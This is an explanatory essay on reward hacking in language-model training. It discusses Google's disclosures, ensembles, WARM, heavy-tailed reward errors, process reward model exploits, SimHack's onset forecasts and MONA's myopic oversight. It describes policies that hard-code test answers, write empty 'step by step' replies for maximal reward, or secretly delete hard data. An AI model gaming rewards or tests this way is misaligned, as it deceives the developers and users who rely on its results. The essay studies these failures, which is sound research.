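Gemma 3 was a better model than Gemma 2, but the final scores don't show how much BOND, WARM or WARP contributed. At 27 billion parameters, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.6 to 89.0. The rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers side by side, rose from 1220 to 1338. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means Gemma 3 would win about 66% of comparisons with Gemma 2. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google credits its new post-training recipe with significant gains in maths and chat. However, that recipe also included learning from a large teacher model and from checked answers to maths problems, and Google had changed the architecture and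 the earlier training too.

The Arena ratings are also limited as evidence about hacking because, although the votes don't come from the reward model, voters may share biases with the raters who supplied the preference data. If both groups favor longer or more heavily formatted answers, a policy that exploits this preference will also do well on Arena, and its high rating will partly reflect that shared error.

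### What Google discloses about Gemini

The most informative public account of Gemini's post-training is a short section of *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google says there that it improved data quality in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, often with help from the model itself. It also says it used more computing power for reinforcement learning and focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards".

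This confirms that Google still used reward models, but the section doesn't describe them or mention reward hacking. More reinforcement learning generally gives a policy more opportunity to find errors in its reward. Google also reports that changes to its algorithms made longer training more stable. The changes may have done this by reducing reward hacking, but training can also become unstable for purely numerical reasons, and Google doesn't say which problem it solved.

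Google says that it designed Gemma 3 together with the Gemini models, but this doesn't confirm that Gemini uses WARM, because joint design could equally refer to architecture or data. It is still a reasonable guess, since Google shares its research internally.

Later documents are less detailed. Model cards, the short summaries Google publishes with its releases, describe the training data in general terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. Theorem proving is well suited to automatic checking, but the card's description of the data doesn't specify how Google rewarded the proofs. It also lists human-preference data, so Google used the new techniques in addition to learning from preferences.

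Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that card for its training data, and a summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) lists the same three categories. These documents show that human preferences still have a role, but not whether Google uses them to build one reward model, an ensemble or a merged model, or how much of the total reward they determine.

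Even the origin of the labels is hard to establish. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI companies on what they disclose, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed". The criterion covers, among other things, whether people annotated the data and whether models generated any of it.

### What a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed procedure. For a maths problem, a program can extract the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. For a coding task, the program can run the policy's code on a set of tests.

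This removes both causes of hacking that Ramé and colleagues describe, at least for the property being checked. There are no preference labels, so there is no label noise to learn. Unfamiliar solutions also get the same test as familiar ones, so the score doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from its training data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, gives a similar reason for using only verifiable rewards. Every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous programmatic check, so the developers didn't need a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

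Google can't train a general chatbot on programmatic checks alone. No such check can determine whether a condolence letter is tactful, whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether an explanation is pitched at the right level. Even on a maths problem, a reward for the final answer is the same whether the solution is clear or barely readable. A learned reward model or another judge has to assess these qualities, and the policy can still exploit its mistakes. If the developer adds a learned score to the result of a check, the policy can also raise one at the expense of the other, as it could with Sparrow's preference and rule scores.

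The check can also be incomplete. Suppose a coding task has three tests, and the policy writes a program that recognises the three inputs and returns stored answers. The program gets the full reward without solving the problem. If the reward for passing the tests is 1 and the KL penalty is λ = 0.1, the best policy increases the probability of every passing program relative to a failing one by a factor of about 22,000.

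| Task | Real solutions before training | Stored answers before training | Real solutions after | Stored answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Hard | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 94.8% |

The reward doesn't distinguish real solutions from stored answers, so their ratio never changes. On the easy task, real solutions start out 100 times as common as stored answers, and training makes the policy almost always correct. On the hard task, the policy learns to cheat under the same reward. Better tests would solve this problem, but a more robust model of human preferences wouldn't help if the tests alone determined the reward.

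### Rewards that a language model writes

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text instead of only outputting a number, sometimes after reasoning about the response. It can therefore compare an answer with a reference solution or work through a list of criteria, which makes it useful for tasks that no simple program can check. Google doesn't define "model-based generative rewards" in *Gemini 2.5*, but the term usually refers to reward models of this kind.

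Such a judge is still a neural network, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors, as happened with the language models that graded rubrics. If the judge and the policy come from the same family of models, they may also share some blind spots. This could happen at Google, which uses Gemini to help train Gemini, but the report has no measurements of it.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) provides a direct test outside Google. The researchers used judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies of the same size and rated the policies with a separate gold evaluator. With a judge they had trained to reason before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later version about 85% of the time. At step 460, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf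 judge was rated higher, at 542.

Reasoning didn't make the trained judge a better source of reward in this experiment. A trained judge that gave only its verdict led to a peak of 961, compared with 476 for its off-the-shelf version. In another test, the researchers trained policies with judges saved at different points in the judges' training. The judge with the highest accuracy on fixed examples wasn't necessarily the best one for training a policy. Ramé and colleagues had seen something similar with ordinary reward models.

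## Do these methods stop reward hacking, or only postpone it?

The evidence mostly suggests that these methods only postpone reward hacking. In most experiments that optimized a policy heavily and checked it with an independent judge, quality eventually fell, however the researchers had changed the reward model. Several of the more encouraging tests stopped too early to detect a decline, or used judges that may have shared the reward model's errors. A delay can still be useful, because real training also ends at some point, possibly before quality falls.

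### Judges and optimization strength

PaLM-L, the language model that had labelled the training data, also judged WARM's best-known result, a 79.4% win rate over a policy trained with a single reward model. WARM treats PaLM-L's verdicts as an oracle, so the win rate measures how well the merged model recovered PaLM-L's preferences. If PaLM-L is biased towards long summaries, the labels, the reward models and the win rate will all share that bias, and padding will count as an improvement. The separately pretrained control reward model was a useful second check. It picked the better of two new summaries 80.1% of the time, compared with about 76% for the reward models it was checking, and it detected the collapse under reinforcement learning.

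Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with two judge models and got different results. The first, T5-XXL, was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and was only slightly more accurate than the XL models on Helpfulness, agreeing with the human label on 71.5% of pairs compared with 69.2%. Its scores for policies trained with pretrain ensembles declined only when the ensemble members were of the smallest size. With PaLM 2, which hadn't seen those data, as the judge, win rates fell as KL grew even with the largest reward models. A researcher using only T5-XXL might have concluded that large pretrain ensembles solve the problem.

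A reward model used to evaluate a policy can be too similar to the one used to train it, even if the two learned from different labels. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each part, and used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two scores diverged as the policy drifted. But both reward models started from the same pretraining, so the training score probably overstated the policy's quality by more than the difference between the two scores.

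The strength of the tests varied even more than the judges.

| Method | Judge | Strongest optimization tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction ensembles | T5-XXL, trained on the same preferences, and a prompted PaLM 2 | Best-of-64 (3.2 nats), and reinforcement learning with weak KL penalties |
| WARM | PaLM-L, which labelled the training data, and a control reward model | Best-of-1,000 (5.9 nats), and reinforcement learning to about 2,000 nats |
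| BOND | The reward model used in training | Reinforcement learning with a moving anchor |
| RRM | A judge comparing responses with GPT-4's answers | Best-of-64 (3.2 nats), and DPO |
| Crome | GPT-4 | Best-of-32 (2.5 nats) |
| Log-sigmoid rewards | A larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, and a prompted PaLM 2 | Reinforcement learning to about 14 nats |

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so WARM's 2,000 nats don't represent hundreds of times as much pressure as best-of-1,000. Among the best-of-N tests, however, KL is a fair measure, and all of them were short. Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula can be rewritten as

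gain = peak gain × [1 − (d / d at the peak − 1)²]

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For the gain to fall 10% below its peak, d has to pass the peak by 32%, which means 73% more KL. If a method moves the peak to 6 nats, a test has to reach 10.4 nats to see that 10% drop, and this takes nearly 90,000 responses per prompt. No best-of-N test in the table used more than 1,000.

### Light and heavy tails

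Mathematics gives some information about the range that experiments didn't reach. If a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both the quality and the error are normally distributed, harder selection always raises true quality. The declines researchers have observed must therefore involve some other kind of error.

One candidate is a heavy-tailed error, for which the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. A normally distributed error exceeds 5 standard deviations about once in 3.5 million cases and practically never exceeds 10. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 3, doubling a threshold divides the chance that the error exceeds it by only 8. With a heavy-tailed error, a score of 10 therefore most likely comes from an ordinary answer with a very large error, whereas with normal distributions it most likely comes from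 an answer whose quality and error are both fairly large.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze a simple kind of selection that keeps every response scoring above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining responses falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

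The table uses invented numbers to illustrate such a collapse and the effect of combining five reward models whose errors are independent. It lists the average true quality of the responses that pass each threshold. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 correctly and overrates the other by at least 1 point. One in 8 of these errors exceeds 2 points and one in 27 exceeds 3, so the errors have a tail exponent of 3.

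| Score needed | One reward model | Mean of five | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.36 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 4.12 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.54 | 5.19 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.02 |

With one reward model, a threshold of 3 keeps about one response in 700 (6.5 nats of KL), and quality is still close to its peak. At a threshold of 5, which keeps one in 89,000 (11.4 nats), most of the gain in quality is gone. A test that stopped at 6 nats would have shown only the improvement.

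Averaging the five scores divides each model's error by five, but any of the five models can make a large error. An error above x in the average needs an individual error above 5x, so its probability is 5 × (1/5)³, or 1/25, of what it was for a single model. This reduction is the same for large errors of every size, so the exponent is still 3. Averaging therefore only postpones reward hacking, since quality peaks at a higher threshold but then collapses to the same 0.31.

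The median does better because three of the five models have to overrate the same response before the median is far wrong. The chance of that scales with the cube of the chance that a single model does so, which raises the exponent from 3 to 9. Quality still falls eventually, but a policy would have to search through more than 10¹⁶ responses to find one that scores 10.

The results in the last two columns hold only if the five models make independent errors. If the models all overrate the same responses by the same amounts, the mean and the median both match the first column. Every ensemble member rewarded lists and long summaries, which were shared errors of this kind. In the same experiments, the median did about as well as the mean, which suggests that rare, independent errors weren't the main problem.

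### What a KL penalty can't rule out

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty may fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and their answers needn't be any better than the reference policy's.

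A policy can gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy if it hacks rarely but uses hugely overrated responses. With the error distribution above, a reference response is overrated by more than 1,000 points once in 10¹² cases. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward with a divergence of only 0.22 nats. If it finds responses overrated by a million points and uses them once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0004 nats, without changing its other responses. With an exponential tail, which counts as light, gaining 10 points this way requires about 10 nats, however overrated the responses are.

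This result doesn't require the error to be independent of quality, and it applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. The reassuring counterpart is that true quality grows without limit as the penalty is gradually weakened, but this assumes that quality has no ceiling, that error and quality both have light tails, and that the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. They also stress that the catastrophic policies are only one family among those that score well. Training may never find these policies. The researchers think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing, in which case true quality could still improve.

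To see which case applies to real reward models, they used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens had light tails with a smaller reward model, but the result with Starling was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

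That is fairly good evidence against the extreme scenario, at least for these models. But a sample of 16,000 can miss a heavy tail. In the illustration, a sample that size would contain about 16 overrated responses, and a plot of the scores would look normal. There would be only a 12% chance that any of the 16 was overrated by more than 5 points.

If real errors do have light tails, something else must explain the declines in quality, most likely a link between error and quality. Gao and colleagues blamed features such as length, which improve quality within the range of the training data but reduce it beyond that range. This can happen however light the tails are.

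Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The log-sigmoid transformation and Preference as Reward both cap the reward for each response. If a developer caps only the average reward, the policy can reach the cap with a few enormous scores, and improving its other responses then brings no further reward.

### Is a later peak enough?

Developers always stop training a policy at some finite KL. If a method moves the peak in quality past the point where they would have stopped anyway, users never encounter the decline, so it hardly matters whether quality would eventually fall with more training.

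Gao and colleagues' formulas suggest that this defence can help a lot. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the formula for reinforcement learning, so a small change in β, the coefficient that bends the curve down, moves the peak a lot. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at about 400 nats. Lowering β to 0.20 moves it to about 3,000 nats and more than doubles the gain in quality at the peak.

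WARM works well for the modest aim of postponing reward hacking. Ramé and colleagues found that, over a wide range of training steps, policies trained with merged reward models beat the comparison policy trained with the best single one. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse in performance without raising its peak. The longer plateau is still useful because it gives the developer more time to notice that something is wrong.

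It is hard to notice when quality starts to collapse, because the training reward keeps rising. The decision to stop training therefore depends on an independent judge, which may share the reward model's errors. Average quality can also hide a hack. If 90% of responses improve by 1 point and 10% turn into hacks that are 3 points worse, the average still rises by 0.6 points and has not yet peaked. Google reported using more computing power for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5, so a method that delays hacking long enough for one model may not delay it long enough for the next.

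The second part of the defence is that developers can retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. Gao and colleagues' calculation implies that, if α and β stay the same from round to round, splitting the run into k rounds multiplies both the peak gain and the distance d at which it occurs by k. In theory, then, endless rounds of retraining would remove the decline after the peak, which neither averaging nor merging does.

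Much depends on the assumption of constant coefficients. New labels would have to be as informative about the hundredth version of the policy as about the first, even though the later version's responses may be longer, more persuasive and harder to tell apart. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, some overoptimization remained after four rounds, even though a gold model supplied the labels. Ramé and colleagues object mainly to the cost of new labels, although a language model can label much more cheaply than people, as PaLM-L did for WARM. Retraining also corrects the reward model only where it differs from its labeller. If the labeller prefers padded responses, each round trains the reward model to score them highly again.

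### How far accuracy at the start can be trusted

Early stopping assumes that a reward model accurate on the reference policy's responses is still useful on responses that differ somewhat from them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives a formula for how much of that usefulness can be guaranteed.

The analysis starts from a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward, measured on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is a demanding standard. A policy that has lost half its peak gain in true reward has overoptimized, but it doesn't count as hacking because it still earns more true reward than the reference policy.

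Let G be the gain in proxy reward, with both rewards in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in each response's probability. Then

true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

The first term is the part of the proxy's gain that carries over to the true reward because the two are correlated. The second is the largest loss in true reward that the change in policy could cause, given that correlation. The formula applies to best-of-N if we assume that scores are normally distributed and no responses repeat.

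| N | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.70 | −0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.10 | −3.22 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee peaks around N = 8 and is gone by N = 64. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing between only two responses is best.

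These are guarantees, not forecasts. If the errors are normal and independent, a reward model with a correlation of 0.9 produces a true gain of 2.11 at N = 64, and the gain keeps growing as N increases. Without those assumptions, the same correlation can still produce a loss. A developer can't distinguish the two cases by measuring accuracy on the reference policy's responses, however many labels are available, because the cases look identical on those responses.

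Liu and colleagues train policies against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. They tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and a tomato-watering robot, and on a language model with a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters and a "true" one of 8 billion. In the language model test, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy. It also did worse than their method in the worst case, but that comparison favours their method, which was trained for the worst case. The evaluation leaves out trajectories in which a policy does something the reference policy never does, and reports separately how common they are. The formula offers no protection in those cases, which are likely to include hacks.

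### When quality has no peak

The argument for stopping early also assumes that quality rises before it falls. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose quality barely rose. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with these scores as the only reward.

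With a process reward model from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions had an average reward of 0.25. The trained policy's solutions averaged 0.64 before rewording and 0.47 after, so about 43% of the improvement came from phrasing. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but it didn't come from correctness either, since so few answers were right.

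The second reward model, from Qwen, scores a solution by its worst step. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This scored well because a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step. Taking the lowest score is a sensible precaution when several reward models score the same response, but taking it across the steps of one solution rewards saying as little as possible.

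Before the training runs, the researchers had attacked the reward models by searching for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. On new problems, the small Skywork model's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92, while a larger Skywork model's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. The Qwen model's score fell. By this test it was the most robust of the three, but it failed fastest once a policy trained against it, because the policy learned to get high scores without giving a solution, which the attack had not tested.

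AIME problems are far too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, and the model could only raise its reward by hacking. The experiment didn't include ensembles, merged reward models or any of Google's other methods, but it shows a limit to any method that only delays hacking. Delaying the peak helps only if the policy can learn something before reaching it. This limit matters because developers increasingly train models on tasks at the edge of their ability.

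### Predicting when hacking begins

If developers could forecast when hacking will take over, they could plan to stop training before it does. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study from Google Research and the University of Illinois, tries to make this forecast for coding tasks. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's attempts are hacks.

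They first did 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems with two small Qwen3 models, deliberately leaving loopholes open. One loophole let the policy pass by satisfying only the example tests, for instance by storing their answers. A policy that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied even between runs with identical settings. More attempts per problem brought the onset forward, probably because the policy was more likely to stumble on a rare hack and be rewarded for it. Starting with easy problems also brought it forward. Late in such a run, correct solutions to the hard problems are scarce, so hacks make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts.

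SimHack simulates training without modelling the network's parameters. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt is a correct solution, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities. It then updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch, because a hack learned on one problem can spread to others. It learns the update rule from a few real training runs.

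Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset of hacking for eight unseen training setups with the 4-billion model. The predicted median onset differed from the observed median by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the setups was 0.85. Forecasts from five runs of each setup were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because individual runs vary so much. They then used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest, correct solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

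This is the best support so far for the view that postponement can be enough. A developer who knows roughly when hacking will take over can nearly double the useful length of a run without changing the reward. But the method depends on a program that recognises each hack, and the simulator learns from runs in which the hack has already appeared. No such program exists for hacks of a preference reward model, such as answers that are slightly too long or too confident. The 50% threshold for onset is also late for a developer who wants to release the policy, since one attempt in three may be a hack well before that point. And the simulator reuses the same pool of problems, so it can't forecast a loophole in a new problem.

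### Limiting what the agent can plan for

Ensembles, merged models and ranks are all meant to make the reward harder to exploit. Google DeepMind has also worked on limiting which kinds of exploitation training can reinforce. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, concerns agents that take many actions in a row. Such an agent can prepare a hack in one step and collect the reward several steps later, and an overseer who examines each action separately may miss the connection.

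Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces the preparation along with the payoff. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The optimization is myopic because later rewards never flow back to earlier actions. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement and not from trial and error.

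Suppose that an agent first cleans a dataset and then builds a forecasting model, and is rewarded for the model's accuracy on the cleaned data. Careful cleaning leads to 80% accuracy, while secretly deleting the difficult cases leads to 95%. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore trains the agent to delete them. Under MONA, the reward for the cleaning step is the overseer's rating of it, say 0.7 for careful work and 0.1 for unexplained deletions. The model's later accuracy doesn't count towards that step, so the agent gains nothing from a plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

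The same restriction would also prevent the agent from learning to delete some of the cases if that were the right thing to do for a reason the overseer had missed. Its long-term planning can improve only as far as the overseer can recognise a good plan, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can find strategies that nobody anticipated. The developer also needs a judgement of every step, which a reward model would usually have to provide.

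*MONA* acknowledges that its method gives up some of the agent's own foresight to exchange multi-step hacking for single-step hacking, which is easier to address. An agent can still write a misleading justification for its deletions and win immediate approval. A chatbot's reply to a single message is usually one step, so MONA would leave the reward model's errors just as exploitable in the systems on which Google tested WARM, BOND and the ensembles.
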